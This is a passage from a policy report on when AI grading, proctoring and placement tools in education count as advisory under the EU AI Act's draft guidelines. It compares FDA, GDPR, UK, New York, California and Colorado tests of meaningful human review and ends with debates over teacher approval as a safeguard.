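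| The tool assigns places itself | Allocation of pupils to public schools by address, siblings and capacity | High-risk |
| The tool watches students during a test | Remote proctoring; real-time behaviour analysis; cameras in exam halls | High-risk |
| The output helps a student choose or learn, and does not count towards a result | Course and programme recommendations to students; language apps; pronunciation feedback; learning companions for students with dyslexia or ADHD | Out of scope |
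| The tool does not evaluate any individual | Admissions chatbot; analysis of trends in education levels | Out of scope |
| The behaviour does not occur during a test | Plagiarism checks on homework; bullying alerts from cafeterias and hallways | Out of scope |
| The tool sorts, converts, matches or calculates | Translating and indexing applications; sorting them by category; averaging grades; checking a test-taker's identity | Exempt |
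| The tool helps staff prepare an assessment | Questions for judging whether a student is ready for a course | Exempt |
| Staff have already done the work that the tool examines | Exam quality checker; review of past grading or admissions; ideas for improving tutors' course recommendations; confirmation of a proctor's suspicion | Exempt |

Whether a tool is high-risk can depend on who receives its advice. A placement tool that recommends advanced mathematics to an educator is high-risk, even though the educator can override it. A tool that gives the same recommendation to the student is out of scope, because she is free to ignore it and the institution bases no decision on it. This distinction seems sensible because educators have power over students, but a tool can also greatly affect a student's education without any institution making a decision. For example, a student who reads that a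 vocational course would suit her best may never apply to university.

The grade calculator averages a student's marks with fixed weights, and the teacher uses the average in her final evaluation. The Commission exempts it as a narrow procedural task, even though the average may almost completely determine the final grade. A tool that proposes a mark for one essay worth 5 percent of the course is high-risk, although it affects the final grade far less. The essay tool judges the student's work, while the calculator only combines judgements that people have already made. The Commission's test might therefore be better described as whether a system adds a judgement about a person.

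The exam quality checker makes no such judgement. It points out bad grammar, ambiguous wording and mismatches with the rubric in an exam a teacher has written. It doesn't change the difficulty of the questions or their educational purpose, and the teacher decides what to do with its suggestions. The Commission exempts it because it improves work a human has already finished.

The tool that reviews past grading meets the condition on patterns instead. It might flag an instructor who has always graded an assignment generously but suddenly gives a group of students low grades for similar work. A human assessor then investigates, and nothing changes automatically. The tool might lose this exemption if a university also used the flags to appraise its lecturers, because that could count as profiling. In a hiring example, the Commission treats a tool that looks for deviations in recruiters' decisions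 as profiling because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

The Commission's draft limits point 3(b) to summative assessment, including intermediate grades that feed into a final one, and excludes formative feedback and adaptive learning systems. The wording of the Act does not obviously support this limit, and a court might not accept it. The Act includes outcomes that steer a student's learning, and an adaptive program steers learning every time it chooses the next problem. The draft also mentions recommending remedial modules as one possible use of an evaluation under 3(b), then puts systems that adjust the difficulty of materials out of scope three paragraphs later.

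The limit also depends on how the provider presents the product. Colleague AI, the platform in the Washington pilot, let teachers choose between formative and summative use. A platform that a company sells for both purposes has a high-risk purpose, even if a teacher uses it only for practice essays.

Plagiarism checks on homework and essays fall outside point 3(d) because students do that work unsupervised and the check comes after they submit it. The Commission accepts that plagiarism can be prohibited behaviour, but it applies the point only to monitoring during a controlled test. AI-writing indicators such as Turnitin's would presumably be treated the same way, though the Commission's example mentions only comparison with existing content. So camera monitoring of a one-hour exam is high-risk, while a check on an essay worth 60 percent of a course is not, although either could lead to a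 misconduct hearing.

### The proctor who already suspects cheating

One exemption is hard to reconcile with the rest of the draft. A human proctor at an online test suspects a student of cheating because she keeps looking away from the screen or types as if copying from something hidden. He asks an AI system to confirm or deny his suspicion. The system, trained on known cheating behaviours, analyses the student's data and reports that her behaviour is consistent with cheating, citing unusual keystrokes or excessive mouse movements. The proctor reads the report and may investigate further, tell her instructor or start a formal investigation. The European Commission says such a system passes the filter because it improves the result of a previously completed human activity.

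This argument has some merit, because the proctor formed his own view before he saw any output, and the tool did not single out the student. Software that scans every test-taker could falsely flag anyone, whereas here a person had a reason to look.

But the proctor does not seem to have completed anything. The Commission explains that this condition requires a finished activity that led to a result. A suspicion is normally the start of an inquiry, and the proctor uses the tool because he has not yet decided whether the student cheated. The condition also rules out a materially different result and any change to the legal position of the person affected. Yet the tool can reverse the proctor's suspicion, and if it confirms the suspicion, it may help to bring about a formal investigation.

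The report is also a specific evaluation of one student's case, and under the draft, a tool that produces a specific evaluation cannot count as preparatory. The Commission exempted the proctor's tool under a different condition, the one on improving human work, so this restriction does not apply. But the draft also requires every condition to be read narrowly and in light of the general rule that an exempt system does not materially influence the decision. It would be odd if a finding of "consistent with cheating" had no material influence on whether a proctor reports a student.

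Profiling is the bigger problem, because a system that profiles people cannot use the filter, whichever condition it meets. The draft defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their behaviour. The system automatically processes one student's keystrokes and compares her behaviour with that of known cheats. The draft also describes profiling as evaluating a person's characteristics or behaviour patterns to place them in a category. "Consistent with cheating" looks like a category, even if the system assesses only a single episode and draws no conclusion about what sort of person she is.

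By the draft's reasoning, the proctor's tool should probably be high-risk, like the real-time behaviour analysis systems that the Commission puts in that class. The two may run much the same analysis, and the main difference is whether the proctor or the software noticed the student first. Experiments on the order of judgement can help show whether that difference changes how people use the output. A university should be wary of relying on this example to buy a confirmation tool while the guidelines are still a draft.

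### The essay marked 14 under the draft

The Commission does not discuss the five arrangements for the essay that a tool marks 14 out of 20. This report applies the Commission's draft to them, assuming that the essay counts towards a final grade. A regulator might disagree with the results.

The comments-only tool is the least certain case. If the teacher reads its comments before she sets her mark, it has given her an evaluation of the student's essay and is probably high-risk, even though it doesn't show her the number. The closest example is the learning assistant whose reports on strengths and weaknesses help teachers set final grades, although those reports also contain grades. If the comments only help the student redraft and play no part in the mark, the tool is out of scope.

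When the teacher marks the essay before seeing the tool's 14, her own marking is complete, but the tool still seems to be high-risk. It produces a second mark that may differ a good deal from hers, and the Commission says that a substantially different solution is not an improvement. The tool also doesn't look for patterns in her past marking. If the final guidelines keep the proctor example, though, suppliers of second-opinion grading tools will have a good argument that their tools are not high-risk, because a teacher who has read an essay and given it 11 has completed much more than a proctor who has noticed a student looking away.

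The draft 14 in the gradebook is a proposed grade, which is the Commission's standard example of a high-risk use. The tools that post the 14 at midnight or at once are also high-risk, because their purpose is to evaluate learning outcomes and they meet none of the four conditions. A tool that waits for a teacher's approval is therefore in the same class as one that posts grades without it, so the classification does little to show whether software or a person decided a mark. The Act uses the category to determine which products need safeguards, and a grading tool may need them in either case.

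If the essay is only for practice, all five arrangements are out of scope, including the one that posts marks immediately with no teacher involved. So a tool that sets marks on its own can be free of duties that apply to a tool that only suggests them.

### What providers and schools must do

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to remain aware of their possible tendency to rely too much on the system, which the article calls automation bias, in particular when the system supplies information or recommendations for a human decision. The drafters thus treated advisory tools as the main setting for this problem.

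Article 14 does not specify how a grading screen should achieve this. It also does not plainly require a person to approve every mark before it takes effect, though the EU's data protection law restricts some fully automated decisions.

Article 26 requires deployers, such as schools, to assign oversight to people who have the competence, training and authority to do it, and to give them the support they need. A school that buys a grading tool to save time and then gives each teacher one hour for 150 essays could struggle to meet this requirement. Deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system from Annex III makes decisions about them or assists in making them. A university would therefore have to tell students about such a tool even if a lecturer made the final decision.

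Article 86 also gives students a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of such a system. They can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies only if the decision has legal effects or affects the student in a similarly significant way, and the student considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. A rejected university application would probably qualify, but a single essay mark of 14 probably would not unless it decided whether the student passed the year.

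Some deployers must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they start using it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on a template for these assessments until 15 January 2027. These deployers will have to use the final template and notify the authorities of the results.

According to Data Protection Report, an organisation such as a school can also take on provider duties if it uses a general-purpose AI tool for a high-risk purpose or creates an agent for one. A university department that sets up an ordinary chatbot to mark final exams could then have to carry out the risk management and produce the technical documentation that the Act requires of a software company. This gives schools a reason to avoid improvised marking with chatbots, a practice that the director of innovation at St Paul's complained about in England.

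These duties do not apply to exempt tools. If the proctor's confirmation tool stays exempt, an accused student could not rely on Article 26 to learn that software had backed the proctor's suspicion, or on Article 86 to get an explanation of the software's role. The provider would only have to document why it claimed the exemption and register the system.

### The delay to December 2027

None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules for education were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and postponed them (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists education among the fields where the rules will apply from 2 December 2027.

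Legal 500 attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. Companies that follow the official standards can presume that they comply with the matching requirements, but European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had just come out and that the rest were still in development. The new dates are fixed, so missing standards will not postpone the rules again unless the EU changes the law.

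A system already on the market before 2 December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include many tools for state schools, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A grading product launched for private colleges before December 2027 and never significantly redesigned could stay outside the rules indefinitely, although few AI products go long without a redesign.

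Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that infer students' emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers a proctoring tool that infers anxiety from students' faces, even if a person reviews each alert.

### The complaint that the rule catches low-risk tools

The e-Assessment Association (eAA), the trade association that responded to Ofqual's July update, objects that the Act's rule covers low-risk assessment tools. Weekly quizzes are probably the best example. The Commission's example of high-risk grading includes quizzes that count towards a final evaluation, with no minimum weight. If a quiz is worth 1 percent of a course, a marking error of 20 points out of 100 changes the student's final grade by 0.2 points. The tool's provider still has the same category of duties as the provider of a tool that marks final exams.

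The European Commission says there is no separate assessment of risk beyond the four conditions of the filter. So if a tool evaluates students and the mark counts, the provider can't avoid the high-risk classification by showing that the tool's errors do little damage, either.

The Commission's reasons in the draft partly answer this objection. High-risk status is not a ban, and the list covers a limited number of uses. Most of what an AI tutor does is out of scope, and so are apps that students use on their own initiative, unless the apps lead to a recognised qualification. On placement tools, the Commission accepts that educators make the final decision, but it points out that a badly designed system can still put students at the wrong level and damage their long-term prospects. That is a good answer for placement, where one recommendation can determine a year of schooling, but it is less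 convincing for the 1 percent quiz.

Small marks add up, however. Twenty quizzes worth 2 percent each make up 40 percent of a course. Random errors would partly cancel out, but a tool that consistently gives second-language writers 5 points too few out of 100 would take 2 points off their final grade. If the exemption covered any single piece of work below a certain weight, the tool would be exempt despite this effect. An exemption based on the tool's total share of the course grade would work better, but the provider would have to know how each school weights its assessments.

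The objection is stronger when the quiz is compared with the plagiarism check on homework. An error in the quiz loses a student a fraction of a point, while an error in the plagiarism check can start a misconduct case, yet only the quiz tool is high-risk. The Commission can correct both classifications without a new law from Parliament and the member states, by adding conditions to the filter and by adding uses that meet the Act's criteria to Annex III.

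## The view that the user must be able to judge independently: medicine, credit and hiring

On a third view, a tool is advisory only if its user could have reached a conclusion without it, which takes information, skill, time and authority. A physics teacher covering for an English colleague may lack the skill to mark a poetry essay. If she needs her head of department's signature to change a suggested mark but not to confirm it, she also has little authority.

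A teacher who has all four can agree with the tool on 98 essays out of 100 and still be the one who decides, because she could have disagreed each time. If she lacks one, her approval adds little, even if given in good faith. The most detailed versions of this view come from outside education, where regulators and courts have had to say what a person needs to disagree with software.

### Medicine: what a doctor must be able to check

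The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In December 2016, Congress removed some software that supports clinical decisions from the legal definition of a device. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains in detail:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns such as a heart trace.
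2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them when she decides about a patient.

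Software that fails any of these remains a device, and its manufacturer may need FDA clearance before selling it. The exemption makes sense because the regulator has less reason to check software before it is sold if a doctor can check its recommendations herself.

To review a recommendation independently, a doctor needs information about the software as well as medical training. The FDA recommends that the supplier state who should use the software and for which patients, what information goes into it, how the developers built and tested it, and how well it performed. For each patient, the doctor should also see how the software applied its logic and whether any data were missing. The most important information should come first, because a doctor can't review a recommendation if its basis is buried in a long document.

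In two of the FDA's examples, the result depends on whether users can judge the recommendation independently. One program lists treatment options for patients with end-stage kidney disease. It passes because the doctor can see the guidelines behind the list, how the patient's data match them, and what was missing from the record. Another program, trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. It fails even though its users are trained and have enough time, because they can't see which parts of the patient's record it used or which variables drove the recommendation. They also don't know enough about the data to judge whether the results apply to their own patients.

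Canvas's AI Nutrition Facts would only partly meet this need for a grading tool. A teacher could learn from the sheet which model gave an essay a 14 and the known risks, but not why the essay got that score.

Software for time-critical decisions fails the FDA's test of independent review, even if the basis of its recommendations is fully explained. The FDA reasons that a professional who must act urgently is unlikely to have enough time to review that basis and is more prone to automation bias. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble, or recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain, may be exempt from device regulation. A program is regulated as a device if it predicts the risk of heart trouble in the next 24 hours, recommends a care pathway for acute back pain after an injury, or sounds an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

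The FDA cites only one source, a 2004 conference paper, for its claim about urgency and automation bias. That is thin support, and experiments with clinicians are a better guide to how often they follow wrong advice. But the argument doesn't depend entirely on automation bias. A doctor who has two minutes can't review the basis of a recommendation if the review takes ten, however alert she is.

### The FDA's revision of January 2026

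The FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. The four criteria are in the statute, so they did not change, and the guidance is not binding. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the 2022 version, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, had argued that the FDA was imposing conditions with arguably no basis in the law.

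At FDA's March town hall for industry, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), officials explained that time pressure now counts only under the criterion on independent review. They said that software warning of harm within 24 hours can still meet that criterion if the professional has time to consider the reasons for the warning. Software built on a large language model can also meet it, they said, if it lets the professional consider the reasons for its output.

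The other change makes it easier for software to offer a single recommendation. The FDA reads the criterion on recommendations as covering ranked or unranked lists of options, but not specific directives. On the ten-level scale of automation, that puts the boundary roughly between level 3, where the computer narrows the options to a few, and level 4, where it suggests one. Since January, however, the FDA has not intended to enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation, as long as only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, a program that meets these conditions can now suggest a particular antibiotic.

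Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA made these changes without seeking public comment, which they call unusual for revisions that were more than minor. The FDA's commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

The revision does not fully specify what evidence suppliers have to provide. The FDA says that some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis of a recommendation, but when someone at the town hall asked how to design such a test, the officials had no specific recommendations. It is much easier for a supplier to show that the reasons are on the screen than to show that a doctor can use them to catch a mistake.

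The FDA does not allow software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers to use the exemption, while the European Commission's draft treats a tool that recommends courses to a student as out of scope. If the test is whether the user can judge independently, the student needs more protection than the educator, because she probably knows less about the courses and has never seen the tool advise anyone else.

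In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes the paper's four degrees of autonomy: information that doesn't direct the user, information that directs an action, action under a professional's supervision, and fully autonomous action. A strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care would belong to the second group. The FDA is considering a higher risk rating for some measuring and diagnostic functions because users often can't verify the basis for the output. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the paper does not set policy.

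### Credit: when the score is the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about individuals that rest solely on automated processing and have legal effects or affect the person significantly (Verfassungsblog, 2023). An organisation can therefore try to avoid the article by arguing that its software only produces a number and somebody else decides.

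The EU's Court of Justice considered this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that gives lenders a score for how likely a person is to meet their payment commitments. A consumer who was refused credit because of such a score asked for information about the logic behind it and for the data to be erased (Thomas Helbing, *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*). An administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether SCHUFA had made an automated decision just by producing the score.

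The Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. It relied on the Wiesbaden court's account that lenders refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was poor. TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* gives the Court's other main reason, which was that consumers would lose protection if the score counted only as a preparatory step. SCHUFA would then fall outside Article 22 and would not have to explain the score, and a lender that had received only the number could hardly explain it either.

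Article 22 applies if the score rules the person out in practice, even if it doesn't trigger the refusal automatically, according to National Law Review's *CJEU Decides on Use of Automatically Generated Scoring Values*. Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* explains that the credit agency must therefore comply with Article 22, not just the lender. The Court also read Article 22 as a general prohibition, so it applies even if nobody complains. The Court sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether an exemption in German law covered SCHUFA's scoring.

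The Court's test, like the EU AI Act's, is partly about influence, but the Court looked at what lenders actually did with the score. The judgment also supports the view that independence matters, because a bank that refuses nearly everyone with a poor score does not seem to be judging applicants for itself.

However, someone who cares only about independence might think the Court went too far. Suppose one bank rejects applicants with poor scores without reading their files, while another studies each applicant's income and debts and refuses almost all of the same people. The two banks would have similar refusal rates, although only the second judged its applicants. The Court did not say how a lender could show that it had done so.

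If a company ranks 5,000 university applicants and the university never opens the files of the lowest 4,500, the company could face the same argument as SCHUFA. A company that suggests essay marks is probably safer, even if teachers confirm nearly all of them, because a single mark rarely affects a student as much as a refused loan.

### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

The UK has since rewritten its version of Article 22. According to *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026), the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced a general ban that had narrow exceptions with a more permissive system based on safeguards. The change took effect on 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement, so its classification depends heavily on how "meaningful" is interpreted.

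Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* explains that, for employers, this means a person must be actively and genuinely involved, able to influence the decision before it takes effect, and authorised to change it. By this standard, a student's right to appeal against a mark the tool has already posted does not make the tool advisory. The tool is also not advisory if it posts marks at midnight on an evening when the teacher is ill.

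The details are still unsettled. On 31 March 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, opened a consultation on draft guidance. Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* expected the final version later in the year, followed by a statutory code of practice. Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* advises organisations to watch for further legislation that defines "meaningful". The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply the term inconsistently.

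### Hiring: New York's narrow definition

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which regulates hiring software, shows what can happen when the definition depends on how the user describes the process. The law covers tools that issue a score, classification or recommendation and "substantially assist or replace" discretionary employment decisions. An employer that uses one must have it independently audited each year for race and gender bias, publish the results and notify applicants. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

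The city's rules define "substantially assist" more narrowly than the phrase suggests. They cover an employer that relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. An employer that weights the score at 45 percent and the interview at 55 percent is therefore outside the law, although the score could easily determine who gets the job.

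Very few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, each under 5 percent. This doesn't prove that the others broke the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have concluded that the law doesn't cover theirs, a judgement it largely leaves to employers. An outsider can't tell whether an employer that has published nothing is breaking the law, which explains the study's title.

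Enforcement has not helped much. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller criticised the city's record and that employers may now face stricter enforcement. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) says the auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches where the city had found one, though the site sells compliance advice and is not a strong source.

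A school could easily avoid a similar definition by saying that the teacher's own reading always counts for more than the tool's 14, a claim that would be hard to disprove.

### California and Colorado

California replaced a broad test of influence with one based on human involvement. National Law Review's *California's Privacy Regulator Had Busy November* describes the state privacy agency's 2023 proposal to regulate any system that facilitated human decisions "in whole or in part". A later draft covered only tools that replaced people or were a key factor in their decisions. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) reports that the agency narrowed the definition again in May 2025 after broad criticism. The final rules apply only when a business uses a tool's output to make a decision without human involvement.

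Human involvement has three conditions. The reviewer must:

- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse the output, along with any other information relevant to the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The three conditions correspond closely to skill, information and authority. The rule doesn't mention time, but a reviewer can't analyse anything without it. If the reviewer meets all three conditions, the business avoids the duties that apply to automated decisions, including the duty to tell people about the tool.

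The rules apply to "significant decisions", which include the provision or denial of "education enrollment or opportunities", according to PYMNTS, a financial news site. That plainly covers admission to a course, but probably not a mark for one essay. California's privacy law applies only to businesses, so it excludes public schools and most non-profit universities. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with this part of the rules.

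Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act before it took effect, keeping a test of influence but reducing the duties. The governor signed the new law on 14 May 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) explains that it applies when an automated tool "materially influences" a consequential decision about a consumer. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it, and the state's attorney general must adopt rules by the same date. *Colorado Narrows AI Law and Shifts Oversight to Decision-Level Disclosure* (2026), a summary by the news aggregator Particle News, lists education among the areas covered.

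### The tests side by side

| Test | Trigger | Who must show what | What people are told |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA criteria | The software fails any of the four criteria, for example because a doctor can't review its basis | The manufacturer, that the intended user can review the basis | The doctor learns what went into the recommendation, how the software works and what was missing |
| GDPR Article 22 after SCHUFA | A lender or other third party draws strongly on a score in a decision with significant effects | The scoring company, that an exception allows the automated decision | The person affected can ask about the logic behind the score |
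| UK Articles 22A–22D | A significant decision has no meaningful human involvement | The organisation, that a person was genuinely involved or that it has the safeguards in place | The person affected learns about the decision and can contest it |
| New York Local Law 144 | A tool substantially assists or replaces an employer's discretion | The employer, that an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias | Applicants get a notice, and anyone can read the audit |
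| California | A business makes a significant decision without human involvement | The business, that its reviewer met the three conditions, if it wants to avoid the duties | The person affected gets a notice and can ask how the business used the tool |
| Colorado, from 2027 | A tool materially influences a consequential decision | The business, that it has given notice, kept records and offered human review | The person affected learns that the business used the tool |

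The FDA's approach informs the person who has to judge the recommendation, while the other rules mainly inform the person affected by the decision, who may be able to complain afterwards but can't prevent the mistake. A school would need to inform both teachers and students, since a notice to students does not help the teacher spot a wrong mark.

### 120 essays at two minutes each

Suppose a teacher has four free hours to mark 120 essays, and a tool suggests a mark for each one. She has two minutes per essay, but at 250 words a minute she would need more than three just to read an 800-word essay. Neither the FDA nor California regulates her marking, but their tests can help show whether the tool is advising her.

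The FDA's criteria on medical data have no real counterpart in education, so the comparison starts with the form of the recommendation. The FDA accepts a single recommendation only when no other would be appropriate, which is hard to claim for an essay that one experienced teacher might give 12 and another 15. A tool that gave the reasons for each of several possible marks would come closer to meeting the FDA's criterion, but it would give the teacher more to read.

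For a teacher to review the result independently, the screen would have to show which parts of the rubric the essay met and which passages supported that judgement. She would also need to know whether the developers had tested the tool on students of this age and on second-language writers, and whether a page had failed to upload. Even if the supplier provides all of this and the teacher is well trained, she still has only two minutes to check the result.

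The tool fails the FDA's test if the reasoning behind the test is applied to teachers. The FDA excludes urgent uses because the doctor can't review the basis for the recommendation, and a heavy workload puts the teacher in the same position. The tool might still pass if the test is read literally, because no one comes to harm if she returns the essays next week. That is more likely if the supplier states that it expects teachers to have enough time.

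This also shows a weakness in judging a product before anyone buys it. The supplier may design the tool for a teacher who has ten minutes per essay, and the school may then give her only two minutes. California's test suits this situation better because it assesses the organisation making the decision and the reviewer it relies on.

Under California's conditions, the teacher probably knows how to interpret a 14, and she has the authority to change it. She must also analyse the output along with other relevant information, the most relevant being the essay. The rule sets no minimum time, so a school could argue that a quick look is enough. But if she can't finish reading the essay, it is hard to see how she has analysed it. The tool has then largely replaced her decision, even though she clicks "approve" 120 times.

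She could instead spend the four hours reading 30 essays properly, at eight minutes each, and let the tool's marks stand for the other 90. The tool would then be advisory for 30 students and decision-making for 90, and the school could at least tell the students that. If she picked the 30 at random and changed six of the marks, she could expect to disagree with about 18 of the other 90 as well. Even without knowing which ones, she would know that the school needed to find her more time or stop counting those 90 marks.

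### A grade has no later outcome

The comparison with medicine fails when it comes to checking whether the tool was right. In the FDA's mammogram example, the developers measured the software's performance against later cancer detection. A doctor who ignores a warning may also find out months afterwards whether the patient had cancer. Over many patients, she can learn when to trust the software.

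Nothing comparable happens after an essay gets a 14, because how the student does next year doesn't show what the essay deserved. The nearest substitute is another teacher's mark, so the accuracy a supplier reports is usually how well its tool agrees with human markers. If those markers were too harsh on second-language writers, a tool that copied them would score well on the supplier's tests. A teacher using the tool could read the full validation report and still not discover the problem.

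Other educational tools are closer to medicine, though their outcomes are harder to interpret. A university can check whether a student on the at-risk list dropped out, but if she stayed, the alert may have been wrong or the tutor's phone call may have worked. A school that places a student in a remedial class sees how she does there, but not how she would have done in the advanced one. Similarly, lenders learn whether borrowers repay, but not whether the people they refused would have.

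A doctor can't see a patient's future heart attack, so she depends on the software's reasons when she judges its prediction. A teacher, however, can read the whole essay and disagree with a mark of 14 even if the tool doesn't explain it. For grading, time to read the student's work may therefore matter more than a good explanation of the mark.

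## Two objections to human approval as a safeguard

A teacher with enough time can still be a poor check on a grading tool. Some critics say teachers defer to the software, so their approval hides the fact that the software made the decision. Others say teachers are less reliable than the software, and that for some tasks it should decide without them.

### Approval as a cover for the machine's decision

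Ben Green makes the first objection in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), which surveys 41 policy documents, 23 of them laws or proposed laws. He uses "oversight" to mean a person's judgement when an algorithm produces a particular result, as when a judge decides whether to follow a risk score. Most of his evidence comes from courts, policing and welfare, but he counts teachers among the officials who apply public policy to individuals. A state school that buys a grading tool is in much the same position as a court that buys a risk score.

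The policies take three approaches, and Green thinks each one fails. Some restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Read literally, such a law lets any token human involvement avoid the restriction, which gives organisations a reason to add a rubber stamp. Others leave the final decision to a person's discretion. Green objects that people are bad at telling when an algorithm is wrong, so they follow some bad recommendations and override some good ones.

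The third approach is to require "meaningful" oversight, which usually involves a reviewer who can override the tool, understands it, and independently weighs all the relevant information. California's later conditions for human involvement are similar. Green objects that none of the policies he read defines "meaningful". He also cites studies in which explanations failed to help people catch mistakes, and others in which automation bias persisted after training.

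A more basic problem is that an institution typically adopts an algorithm because it expects it to do better than its staff, then asks the same staff to find the algorithm's mistakes. Green argues that judging the quality of a prediction is harder than making one. Similarly, to check a tool's mark of 14 properly, a teacher has to do the whole original job of reading the essay and reaching her own mark, then work out which mark is right if they differ.

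Green's second objection is that requiring human oversight makes officials feel safe adopting tools they might otherwise have rejected, because oversight sounds protective. He thinks that if a tool is too unreliable to use without frequent corrections, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

Requiring human approval also shifts blame from those who build and deploy a system to those who use it. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed its users, and the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but the chief and the companies had chosen to put the system into use, and the chief had admitted that it was wrong 96 percent of the time.

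In a school, for example, a head teacher might buy a grading tool and allow each teacher one hour for 150 essays. If a parent then complains that the marks are too low for students writing in a second language, the supplier can say that its product only makes suggestions, and the head can say that a teacher approved every mark. Only the teacher's name is on the result, although she chose neither the tool nor the deadline.

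### Proof before adoption

Green assumes that human review does not work until somebody shows otherwise, so he wants the institution to prove that it works before adopting the tool. He does not want to remove the reviewer and let the algorithm run by itself.

Under Green's proposal, a government agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for a particular decision. He would ban some uses outright, including facial recognition by the police. For other uses, the justification would depend on how much individual discretion the decision needs and how well the algorithm has done in rigorous tests. If the agency wants people and the algorithm to work together, it must also show that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests laboratory experiments with members of the public, then with the staff who would use the tool, followed by continued monitoring. The agency would publish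 its case and could not use the algorithm until the public or a democratically accountable body had approved it.

A school district could run a version of this test. Suppose it takes 200 old essays whose marks several experienced markers agreed on, and assigns wrong draft marks to 40 of them. Teachers then review all 200 draft marks at their normal pace. If they correct 30 of the 40 and leave most of the good marks alone, the district has some evidence that its approval step protects students. If they correct only six, the step is mostly a formality. A small school could not manage this, but an exam board or a large district could, and it could publish the results for others. The main difficulty is that teachers who know they are in an experiment may check more carefully than they would at the end of the school year.

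Defenders of human approval can reply that some reviewers do catch errors. Green himself cites a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's mistakes. A teacher who corrects one wrong mark in four is a weak safeguard, but students are better off with her than without her, provided she doesn't make as many correct marks wrong.

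Without the teacher, the tool would produce the same marks, but nobody would be answerable for each one. Green could fairly respond that the head and the supplier have more power over the outcome than she does. But a school can hold the teacher responsible for the marks she had time to review, and the head responsible for the choice of tool and the time the teacher was given. Green's argument seems strong against a school that relies on approval alone, but weaker if the school has also tested the tool.

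### The case for letting the machine decide

Human markers are not a very steady standard for judging software. In *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course*, Olivos, Kamelski and Ascui-Gac (2025) cite evidence of racial and gender bias in teachers' evaluations, and of a halo effect, in which a teacher's past experience of a student influences the next mark. Markers have also judged work differently before and after lunch, and have become inconsistent when they graded many tests without a break.

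A teacher who reviews 120 draft marks brings all of this to the review. If she is tired and changes a correct mark to a wrong one, the approval step has harmed the student. So, the argument goes, the tool should set the mark for some tasks. People would re-mark a sample to check that the tool's standard has not drifted, and any student who thought a mark was wrong could appeal to a human. This would save a lot of time. It would also be more honest than an approval step that nobody has time for, because the school would admit that the software had decided.

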